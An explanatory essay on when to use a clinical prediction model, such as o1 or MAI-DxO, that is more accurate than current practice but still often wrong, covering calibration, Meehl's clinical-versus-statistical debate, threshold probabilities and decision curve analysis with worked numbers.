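# Whether to use a clinical prediction model that is right more often than current practice but still often wrong

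## What it means to be right more often and still often wrong

A clinical prediction model is a rule that uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, test results and notes in the record, to predict, for example, whether the patient has a certain disease or will have a heart attack within ten years. Some models are point scores that a nurse can add up on paper. Others are computer programs trained on many thousands of records, and in recent years these have included large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. Clinicians use the predictions to decide whom to test, treat, admit or send home.

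All of these models make mistakes, but so do clinicians and health services. A model therefore has to beat current practice, meaning what happens to patients now without the model, including missed, late or absent care. A model can do that and still be wrong about a large share of patients, in which case it is not obvious whether anyone should use it.

For example, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared second opinions from o1, a language model made by OpenAI, and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 76 randomly selected cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay: triage, when staff sort new arrivals by urgency; the first assessment by an emergency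 physician; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told which came from the model, and could rarely guess. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

At triage, o1 had a correct list for 51 of 76 patients (67.1%), against 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two physicians. The model did better than both physicians but was still wrong about 25 patients. All three improved as more information came in. By admission, o1 had reached 81.6% and the better physician 78.9%, a gap of two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the two earlier stages. The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available and all three made the most mistakes.

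With 76 patients, the sampling error on a result of 67% is about eleven percentage points either way, and the two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. The model and the physicians worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey or hear that she is in distress. None of the lists changed how a patient was treated, so the experiment does not show whether the model's advice would have improved anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept, partly because emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next, and less on naming the disease. OpenAI had also replaced the model before the paper came out.

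A model's accuracy also depends on what counts as correct, so the same answers can honestly be reported as about half right or nearly perfect. In another of their experiments, Brodeur and colleagues gave an early version of o1 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its first suggestion was right in 52% of them, and the right answer was somewhere on its list in 78.3%. In 97.9%, the list included a suggestion that was right, very close or at least helpful.

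Newer systems score higher but are still often wrong. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company presented in *Science* in October 2026, chooses questions and tests step by step before it gives a diagnosis, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in simulations MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 unusually hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references, and in 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

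*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of this kind, including the Boston one. In all eight, the AI system working alone outscored physicians working without it. Its scores ranged from about 44% to 97%, on measures too different to average. The comparison by Ferber and colleagues, which used stored emergency records covering eight diagnoses, is closer than most to ordinary hospital work. The system was right in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%, so the system still got the diagnosis wrong for about one patient in eight.

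None of these is quite a comparison with current practice. The Boston physicians were reading records, and the ones in Microsoft's benchmark worked alone, without specialist colleagues to ask. A real patient may have a team of doctors and a second look the next morning, or may have no doctor within reach. The true gap between the model and current practice could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the published one, depending on where the patient lives.

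### An example with fixed numbers

A yes-or-no prediction about a single condition is easier to reason about than an open list of diagnoses, which can be wrong in many ways. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them have some condition. The base rate is the share of patients in a group who have the condition or will have it, which here is 10%. Flagging a patient means predicting that he or she has the condition.

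Current practice flags 150 patients. It finds 60 of the 100 who are ill, misses 40, and raises 90 false alarms. The model flags 95 patients. It finds 50 of the 100 who are ill, misses 50, and raises 45 false alarms. The last column below is for a clinic that flags nobody.

| | Current practice | The model | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition, found | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Have the condition, missed | 40 | 50 | 100 |
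| Do not have it, false alarm | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Do not have it, correctly not flagged | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Wrong predictions in total | 130 | 95 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 53% | no flags |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, and it does not distinguish between kinds of error. The model is more accurate than current practice, with 905 correct predictions against 870.

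Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model or clinician flags. The model is less sensitive than current practice, flagging 50 of the 100 patients with the condition, compared with 60. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model or clinician does not flag. It is higher for the model, at 855 of 900 patients, compared with 810 for current practice.

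A patient who has been flagged will want a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is 60 out of 150 (40%) under current practice and 50 out of 95 (about 53%) with the model. (The model also makes 95 errors in total, by coincidence.) So a flag from the model is better evidence of illness than a flag under current practice, but the model flags fewer of the patients who are ill.

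The last column shows that a clinic that flagged nobody would be right about 900 patients in 1,000. That is more accurate than current practice and only five patients short of the model, but it would help no one. Greater accuracy is therefore not enough reason to use the model, because the same reasoning would also justify shutting the diagnostic service.

The reason is visible in the arithmetic:

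accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

When 10% of patients are ill, specificity affects accuracy nine times as much as sensitivity does, because there are nine times as many healthy patients as ill ones. The model's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905. If half the patients were ill, current practice would be 75% accurate and the model 72.5%, assuming the sensitivity and specificity of both stayed the same, which they might not. The two are equally accurate when a third of the patients are ill. A model that is more accurate than current practice in one group of patients can therefore be less accurate in another, even if the model itself doesn't change.

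The same problem arises outside the prediction of disease. Two physicians graded the tests that the early version of o1 had proposed for the journal puzzles, and they agreed on 87% of cases. Nearly all the proposals earned the top mark, so the graders would have agreed most of the time by chance. Brodeur and colleagues also report a statistic that allows for chance agreement, which was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

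### Wrong about a patient, or wrong about a risk

Many prediction models return a risk, such as 20%, rather than a yes or a no. The software raises a flag when the risk is above a cut-off that somebody has chosen. This makes it harder to define what counts as wrong.

Suppose a model gives a woman a 20% risk of a blood clot in the lung, and she turns out to have one. It is tempting to say the model was wrong about her. But an estimate of 20% means that about one in five patients like her will have a clot, and she may simply be the one. Her case on its own cannot settle whether the estimate was good. (A single patient can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%.)

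We need a group of patients to check a risk estimate. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. If 100 patients receive that estimate and 22 have clots, the estimate fits the result. Even 15 or 26 clots could easily be due to chance. If 40 have clots, the model is badly calibrated because its estimates are half what they should be. A doctor who relied on them was misinformed about all 100 patients, including the 60 who had no clot.

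Even a well-calibrated model makes errors. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk, given everything known about them. If the clinic flags none of them, it misses 20 people, and if it flags all of them, it raises 80 false alarms. Changing the cut-off won't help, because nothing yet distinguishes the 20 from the 80. More information would help. A blood test might sort them into 50 patients with a risk of 2% and 50 with a risk of 38%. The clinic could then flag the second group, missing one person and raising 31 false alarms. Additional information probably explains much of o1's improvement in Boston between triage and admission. A better model would fix some errors, while others reflect how little was known at the time, and the error rate alone isn't enough to tell how many there are of each kind.

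Good calibration is not enough to make a model useful either. In the running example, 10% of the 1,000 patients have the condition, so a program that gave every patient a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat.

Clinicians also estimate risks, though often without stating them. Brodeur and colleagues compared the early version of o1 with 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had estimated the chance of disease in five primary care cases, before and after a test result. They judged the estimates against reference probabilities that an expert panel had derived from the medical literature. This is a fairer way to judge a probability than checking whether one patient turned out to be ill, but it does not test calibration, which requires observed outcomes. The clinicians' estimates varied far more widely than the model's. If that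 holds in ordinary clinics, a patient's estimated risk currently depends a good deal on which clinician they see.

### Wrong and harmful

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and the patient ends up worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. A false alarm may take up an hour and require a blood sample, or it may lead to an operation the patient did not need. A missed case may be caught at the next appointment with no harm done, but if the condition is sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, the patient may die before then.

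This is why the running example leaves the condition unnamed. The model misses ten more patients than current practice does, and those misses could be a minor matter or a serious failure, depending on facts that are not in the table.

There is little evidence that a model with a better overall score also avoids dangerous mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with NOHARM, a benchmark that *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist, and had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. They compared 31 language models' recommendations with those ratings, counting harm from leaving out something necessary as well as harm from bad advice. The recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's safety on this test was only moderately correlated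 with its scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge, so those scores are a weak guide to how often it might hurt someone.

Brodeur and colleagues similarly found that a model scored much higher than physicians for its written reasoning but had no clear lead in avoiding the most serious errors. On 20 teaching cases, graders gave the early o1 full marks for its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, and gave attending physicians full marks in 28 of 80. The model typically listed 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which a doctor must consider at the outset because overlooking them is so dangerous, but this was not significantly better than the physicians. That comparison used fewer than 20 responses from each group, so a real advantage could have gone undetected.

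In the running example, the model makes 35 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients than current practice. It raises 45 fewer false alarms but misses ten more people who are ill. Net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, weights each kind of error. The model still gets 95 patients wrong, and it matters whether current practice would also get them wrong or would get them right. The question is when a model like this is worth using, given that it may leave some of those 95 patients worse off.

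## Whether a better average is a reason to follow a formula

Psychologists were arguing about whether to trust formulas over clinicians before most hospitals had a computer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method, a professional considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table built from past cases combines the facts, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

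*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains the conditions Meehl set for comparing clinicians with formulas. The prediction must have a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide, and the clinician and the formula must use the same information. That information can be anything someone can record, including a psychiatrist's rating of how well a patient understands his illness, so a formula may depend on clinical skill for its inputs. Meehl also wanted a safeguard against formulas that merely fit the quirks of the cases they came from. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains that the usual safeguard is to test the formula on new cases.

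Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Listing possible diagnoses, as o1 and the Boston physicians did, is an open-ended task, so the older evidence cannot settle who is better at it. That evidence does bear on a yes-or-no flag for one condition, as in the running example.

The case for following the formula has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On predictions of this kind, a sound formula is right at least as often as clinicians are, and usually more often.
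2. When the formula and the clinician disagree about a patient, nobody can follow both.
3. If nothing else shows which of them is right about this patient, it is better to follow the one that is right more often.
4. So the clinician should follow the formula.

The second premise needs stating because many clinicians say they use both methods. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reply with the example of an applicant to dental school. If an equation predicts that he will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit him or turn him away. Grove and Meehl consider it unethical to use the less accurate method when people's freedom or livelihood depends on the prediction.

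### The evidence for the first premise

An early study, by Wittman in 1941, covered 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to have electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff met and forecast how each patient would do, on five steps from no improvement to remission. In Grove and Meehl's account, forecasts made with a 30-item scale were right for roughly 81% of all the patients, and the psychiatrists' forecasts were right for about 45%. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

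Dawes and colleagues describe a similar result in cancer medicine, from a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, and rated each slide on nine features and on overall severity. Their overall ratings bore little relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined their nine feature ratings did predict survival, though only modestly, so the pathologists had noticed things that mattered but had not combined them well.

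Grove and Meehl summarise 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. They counted a study as a tie unless the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, so some of the ties include a difference of several points. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's summary, 46% of the comparisons favoured the formula, 48% were close and under 6% favoured the clinicians. The few studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference to how well clinicians did. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found much the same in 2006. Recht reports that of 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians.

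The philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, consider this finding solid enough to call it the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. They hold that statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and typically more reliable.

The record in bedside diagnosis is less impressive. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. It compared how many patients each method cleared and how many of those turned out to be ill. The rule did not do better on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons. The share of missed diagnoses was similar in 36, and in nine of those the rule raised fewer false alarms. In eight others, the rule missed more diagnoses.

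Two studies in the review, both of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, are examples of such results. In one, of 7,940 patients, doctors' judgement had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 70%, and a point score called the Wells score did about as well, with 68% and 72%. In the other, of 8,138 patients, a checklist called the PERC rule had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, compared with 71% and 69% for the doctors. About 7% of those patients had a clot, so the checklist was right for roughly 30% of patients and the doctors for 69%, although the checklist missed far fewer clots.

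These doctors had advantages that Meehl's rules would not have allowed. They had examined the patients, and in most of the comparisons they had first recorded their findings on a structured form, which may have sharpened their judgement. But the researchers who worked out a prediction rule's answer afterwards may often have known the diagnosis, which would bias the comparison in the rule's favour. I would not assume the first premise holds for any particular medical model until somebody has compared that model with the clinicians it would advise.

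### Accepting error to make less error

Even when the formula is clearly more accurate, following it means knowingly getting some patients wrong. Einhorn argued in 1986 that one must accept error to make less error. In his view, statisticians make fewer mistakes because they assume from the start that they will get some cases wrong, whereas clinicians look for the causes at work in each case and hope to explain every one.

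Einhorn drew on experiments in probability learning, in which people repeatedly guess which of two events will come next. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with some illness relapse, and that nothing distinguishes them beforehand from the 30 who stay well. A doctor who predicts a relapse for everybody is right about 70 patients. The predictions are wrong for every one of the other 30, which looks careless, and a conscientious colleague may try to catch those 30 as well by predicting relapse for 70 patients and good health for 30, in line with the known frequencies. Since the colleague cannot tell the patients apart, the expected share of correct predictions is

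0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The colleague picks out nine of the patients who stay well, but wrongly reassures 21 who relapse. Trying to catch every case raises the number of errors from 30 to 42.

People find it hard to stick to the better strategy. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants guessed which of several baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, truthfully, that a simple rule based on team standings would pick the winner 70% of the time. On average, participants did worse than if they had always followed the rule, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

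The calculation depends on the patients being indistinguishable. If the colleague had a real clue that some patients were healthy, such predictions would improve the total if more than half of them were right. Einhorn therefore treated both approaches as gambles, because a person who keeps looking for patterns may come to believe in false ones but may miss a real one by settling for the 70%.

### Allport's objection

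The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that the rate of an outcome in a group is not each member's chance of that outcome, because psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial". If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is certain to offend again or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his own life, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which.

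Austin Bradford Hill, the British epidemiologist who championed the randomised trial, responded in 1952 to the objection that patients differ too much for statistics to be useful. He argued that if this were true, doctors could not learn from earlier patients either. Doctors choose treatments by what they have seen work before, in two or three cases or in twenty, so they also rely on frequencies, but from a smaller sample.

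In one of Grove and Meehl's two examples, a patient facing a dangerous operation asks how many people die during it, and the physician replies that the patient is unique and should not want to be a mere statistic. The patient would be right to find that evasive. In the other, a dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette with a choice of two six-chambered revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. The prisoner will play only once, so the odds don't describe a long run of games, but any prisoner who wants to live will choose the revolver with one round.

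I think these replies refute Allport's conclusion but not his whole objection. He may well be right that a full account of the causes would settle each case, but nobody making the prediction has one, and a clinician who rejects the 80% has to use some other estimate instead. Bishop and Trout observe that people who resist the formulas often accept that the formula will be right more often in the long run, and deny only that they should believe it this time. Bishop and Trout attribute this to overconfidence. In one experiment they cite, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time.

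The remaining difficulty is that a patient belongs to many groups at once. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. Insurers' tables give one figure for a white man of 75. The figure rises if he has a damaged heart valve, falls if he walks five miles a day and rises again if his heart muscle has thickened. Each figure is correct for its own group. Adding facts makes the group more like the patient but also smaller, and the frequency in a very small group is unreliable. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough to divide people into 1,024 groups. Two well-made models can therefore give the same patient different risks without either being mistaken. This is a reason for a clinic to ask which facts a model uses, but not a reason to prefer unaided judgement, which faces the same difficulty.

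### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to following a formula. In Grove and Meehl's version, a formula gives a probability of 84% that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Standing by the formula would be absurd. Clinicians often feel that they too know something decisive that the formula leaves out.

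The third premise already allows for this, because it applies only when nothing else shows who is right. The dispute is over how often clinicians really have such knowledge. Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from the patients on whom they disagree. With two possible outcomes, exactly one of them is right about each of those patients. If d is the share of patients on whom the clinician departs from the formula, and r is the share of those departures that are right, then

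clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × (2r − 1)

A clinician who departs from the formula for 10% of patients and is right in 40% of those cases is two percentage points less accurate than the formula overall. If such departures were usually right, clinicians would be more accurate than the formulas, and in most studies they are not. In the running example, current practice makes 130 errors and the model makes 95, so among the patients on whom they disagree, the model must be right for 35 more patients than current practice is.

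Grove and Meehl themselves point out that this reply does not show that clinicians are bad at spotting broken legs. Most disagreements with the formula may arise because people weigh the same facts inconsistently from one patient to the next. Suppose a doctor departs from the formula for 100 patients. In 20 cases she knows a decisive fact, and she is right about 18 of them. In the other 80 she is inconsistent and is right about 30. She is right about 48 of the 100 and the formula about 52, so she looks slightly worse overall, even though she did much better than the formula in the 20 cases. Her best policy would be to follow the formula except in those 20. Grove and Meehl recommend something similar, a high threshold for overruling the formula, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it.

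The broken leg is a strong case for overruling a formula because both the fact and its effect are beyond doubt. Grove and Meehl say that predictions of human behaviour rarely offer either kind of certainty. Medicine offers both more often. If a model flags a man for appendicitis but a surgeon removed his appendix ten years ago, a clinician can ignore the flag without further research. A hunch that a patient "looks like a survivor" lacks that certainty. Bishop and Trout warn that experts see broken-leg exceptions more often than they occur. Experiments can test whether clinicians can tell good reasons for overruling a model from bad ones.

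Once someone identifies a useful fact, a statistician can usually add it to the formula. For example, the intensive care score APACHE-II did worse than a specialist who had seen the patients, but its successor, APACHE-III, did better than specialists' judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital, according to Dawes and colleagues. Adding facts works less well for oddities that are each very rare, even if together they affect many patients.

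### Recht's objection that the contest is rigged

Recht accepts that formulas win these comparisons but thinks the result is much less surprising than it looks, because once both sides agree to score predictions by how well they do on average, the formula wins almost by definition.

The derivation starts with a forecaster who has some recorded facts about each of N patients and makes a prediction p for each one. The outcome y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. A scoring rule S(p, y), which everyone has agreed on beforehand, sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's score is the average penalty over all N patients, and lower is better.

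Next, sort the patients into groups whose recorded facts are identical. The prediction may depend only on those facts, so everyone in a group must receive the same one. If a group has n patients and a share q of them have the condition, it adds this much to the average:

(n / N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The forecaster can choose only p, and the choice for one group doesn't affect the others. The best overall result therefore comes from minimizing the bracketed expression in each group. That expression contains only p, the frequency q and the scoring rule, so the best prediction depends only on q and the rule.

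If the penalty is 1 for a wrong yes or no and 0 for a right one, the best answer is yes when q is above one half and no when it is below. Another common rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty at (p − y)² and lets p be any probability. The group's average penalty is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so the best forecast is the group's frequency. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best decision. A clinician who works from the same facts can match a perfect table of frequencies but cannot consistently beat it.

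The derivation is correct, but it describes the best rule anyone could choose after seeing all the outcomes. A real formula has to estimate the frequencies from earlier patients. Recht lists several ways this can go wrong, including missing data, uninformative facts and populations that change faster than anyone updates the formula. So the derivation cannot show that a particular model will beat a particular group of doctors, and the near-ties in Sanders and colleagues' review are consistent with it.

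It also leaves much of the evidence unexplained. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. The definition of an average doesn't rule out a better-informed forecaster winning, yet the clinicians seldom did. Some of the winning formulas were also far from optimal. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, describe an experiment by Dawes and Corrigan in which formulas with randomly chosen weights were more reliable than human experts, provided each fact counted in the right direction. Random weights work when the outcome is hard to predict and the facts overlap, as exam results and school grades do, because almost any sensible weighting then gives similar answers. They may not work when a single test is nearly enough to make the diagnosis.

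The experts seem to be handicapped mainly by inconsistency, along with poor feedback on their past predictions. In 1970 Goldberg asked 29 psychologists to tell psychosis from neurosis using only the results of a personality test, and then built a formula to imitate each psychologist. Of the 29 formulas, 26 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

Bishop and Trout also answer the complaint that such contests exclude the subtle impressions on which experts rely. Clinicians can usually turn an impression into a rating and enter it in the formula. When researchers let people interview candidates freely as well as read their files, the predictions became worse. But those interviewers were mostly judging applicants and prisoners, so I hesitate to extend the result to a doctor examining a patient's abdomen.

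Recht's more lasting point is that the average leaves out some of what matters. Doctors may weigh benefits that the scoring rule omits, and the people affected care more about their own outcomes than about the average. The revolver example partly answers this, because people who do not know how their own case will turn out have good reason to want the better odds. It does not settle whether a hospital may impose those odds on them, or which errors the average should count most heavily.

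The choice of scoring rule can reverse the decision. The clinic in the running example might know only that 10% of its 1,000 patients have the condition. Flagging nobody would then be best if all errors counted equally, but flagging everyone would be best if a missed case counted ten times as much as a false alarm.

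## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Ranking models by accuracy means treating a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and think the assumption is rarely right in medicine or criminal justice. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. At the third, on health, the most common was the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones and also leaves out how serious each error is.

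Decision analysis starts from what happens to the patient after the prediction.

### The risk at which it becomes worth acting

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. The doctor can treat or not, and the patient may or may not have the disease, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which needs only two differences between those utilities:

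B = utility if ill and treated − utility if ill and untreated

H = utility if healthy and untreated − utility if healthy and treated

B is the gain from treating someone who has the condition, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. If the patient has the disease with probability p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

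p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a patient or clinician would choose to act. If the gain is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. "Treatment" here can be any action, including a biopsy or a referral.

The threshold depends on the treatment as well as the disease. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack, because at that level the drug lowers the risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug were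 twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give a fuller example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. For each outcome, they estimated the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill. The estimates were 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one, 5% for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour and 0% for a benign tumour left alone. So B is 95 − 15 = 80, H is 5 − 0 = 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

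A cut-off of 31% made the fewest errors in the study's data. About 41% of the women had cancer, so the reported sensitivities and specificities imply that raising the cut-off from 6% to 31% would reduce errors from about 238 to 138 per 1,000 women. There would be about 41 more missed cancers and 142 fewer unnecessary operations. On the same estimates of harm, about 33 more women would die or become severely ill because of a missed cancer and about seven fewer because of unnecessary surgery, so the 31% cut-off is much worse despite making fewer errors.

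Pauker and Kassirer also considered a doctor who can order a test before deciding, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, should treat without testing. In between, the test is worth its risks because the result could change the decision. Similarly, a prediction model can help only the patients whose care it might change.

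The threshold for treatment also depends on what the model predicts. Suppose a quarter of untreated patients with a disease suffer a dangerous clot, and a drug prevents 80% of those clots but causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of people who take it. The drug prevents a clot in 20% of people with the disease, so it is worth giving once the chance of disease exceeds 2/20, or 10%. In a patient known to have the disease, it is worth giving once the risk of a clot exceeds 2/80, or 2.5%. These thresholds agree, because a 10% chance of disease carries a 2.5% risk of a clot. But a clinic that compared a predicted risk of a clot with the 10% threshold would wrongly leave patients with risks between 2.5% and 10% untreated. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe this mistake as double counting, because it uses the clot both to define the disease and to measure its harm.

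### From a threshold to a score for the whole clinic

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold to score a model on a whole group of patients. Compared with treating nobody, any way of choosing patients gains B for each true positive (an ill patient it flags) and loses H for each false positive (a false alarm):

total gain = true positives × B − false positives × H

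Dividing by B makes one true positive the unit. At a threshold probability t, the ratio H/B equals t/(1 − t), which is the odds at the threshold, so nobody needs to know B and H separately. Dividing by the number of patients, n, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

A formula that counts true positives does not need a separate term for missed cases, because the number of ill patients is fixed and each missed case means one fewer true positive.

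In the running example, current practice finds 60 of the 100 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms, while the model finds 50 and raises 45. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true positive. Per 1,000 patients, the scores are

current practice: 60 − 90/9 = 50

the model: 50 − 45/9 = 45

The model makes 35 fewer errors but is worse, by the equivalent of five ill patients found. At a threshold of 25% the odds are 1/3, and the order reverses:

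current practice: 60 − 90/3 = 30

the model: 50 − 45/3 = 35

A clinic that switches from current practice to the model misses ten more ill patients and spares 45 healthy ones a false alarm, so it avoids 4.5 false alarms for each extra miss. The switch is worthwhile if a missed case is less than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 10% threshold, a missed case is nine times as bad, so avoiding 45 false alarms makes up for only five of the ten extra misses. At 25%, a missed case is three times as bad, so avoiding them would make up for 15 misses. The two methods are equally good at the threshold t where 10 = 45 × t/(1 − t), which is 10/55, or about 18%.

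The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients at several thresholds. Flagging nobody always scores zero.

| Threshold | Current practice | The model | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58 | 49 | 82 |
| 5% | 55 | 48 | 53 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| about 18% | 40 | 40 | −100 |
| 25% | 30 | 35 | −200 |
| 50% | −30 | 5 | −800 |

The bottom row counts missed cases and false alarms equally, as accuracy does. The model therefore beats flagging nobody by five, which is also the difference in correct predictions (905 versus 900).

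These counts are the same at every threshold because the model in the example gives only a yes or a no. If it gave each patient's risk, a clinic with a 10% threshold could flag everyone whose risk was at least 10%. The clinic would probably flag more than 95 patients, finding more cases but also raising more false alarms, and the model might then beat current practice. Before rejecting a model for a low net benefit, a clinic should check whether the cut-off was wrong.

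### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against the threshold probability. To draw one for a model that predicts risks, an analyst picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives among patients whose predicted risk is at or above it, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for other thresholds. Changing the threshold also changes the weight given to false alarms, because someone whose threshold is 5% must think that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

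Most graphs also include lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the base rate on the left and falls as false alarms count for more, crossing zero where the threshold equals the base rate. The reader finds a threshold on the horizontal axis and sees which line is highest there.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains the crossings in terms that clinicians already use. A model is better than treating no one when its positive predictive value is above the threshold. In the running example, this value is 40% for current practice and about 53% for the model, so their net benefits fall to zero at those thresholds. A model is better than treating everyone when the share of ill patients among those it does not flag is below the threshold. Current practice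 leaves 850 patients unflagged, of whom 40 (4.7%) are ill, and the model leaves 905, of whom 50 (5.5%) are ill. So the clinic should flag everyone if its threshold is below 4.7%, keep current practice from there to about 18%, use the model from about 18% to about 53%, and flag nobody above that.

Only some of the risk thresholds on the graph's horizontal axis matter for a given decision. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how a urologist might set the range for prostate biopsy. The urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, a threshold of 10%, but has colleagues who would act at 6% or 7%. Below 5% a biopsy makes little sense, since about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Hardly any patient would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The graph therefore needs to cover only thresholds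 from 5% to 20%.

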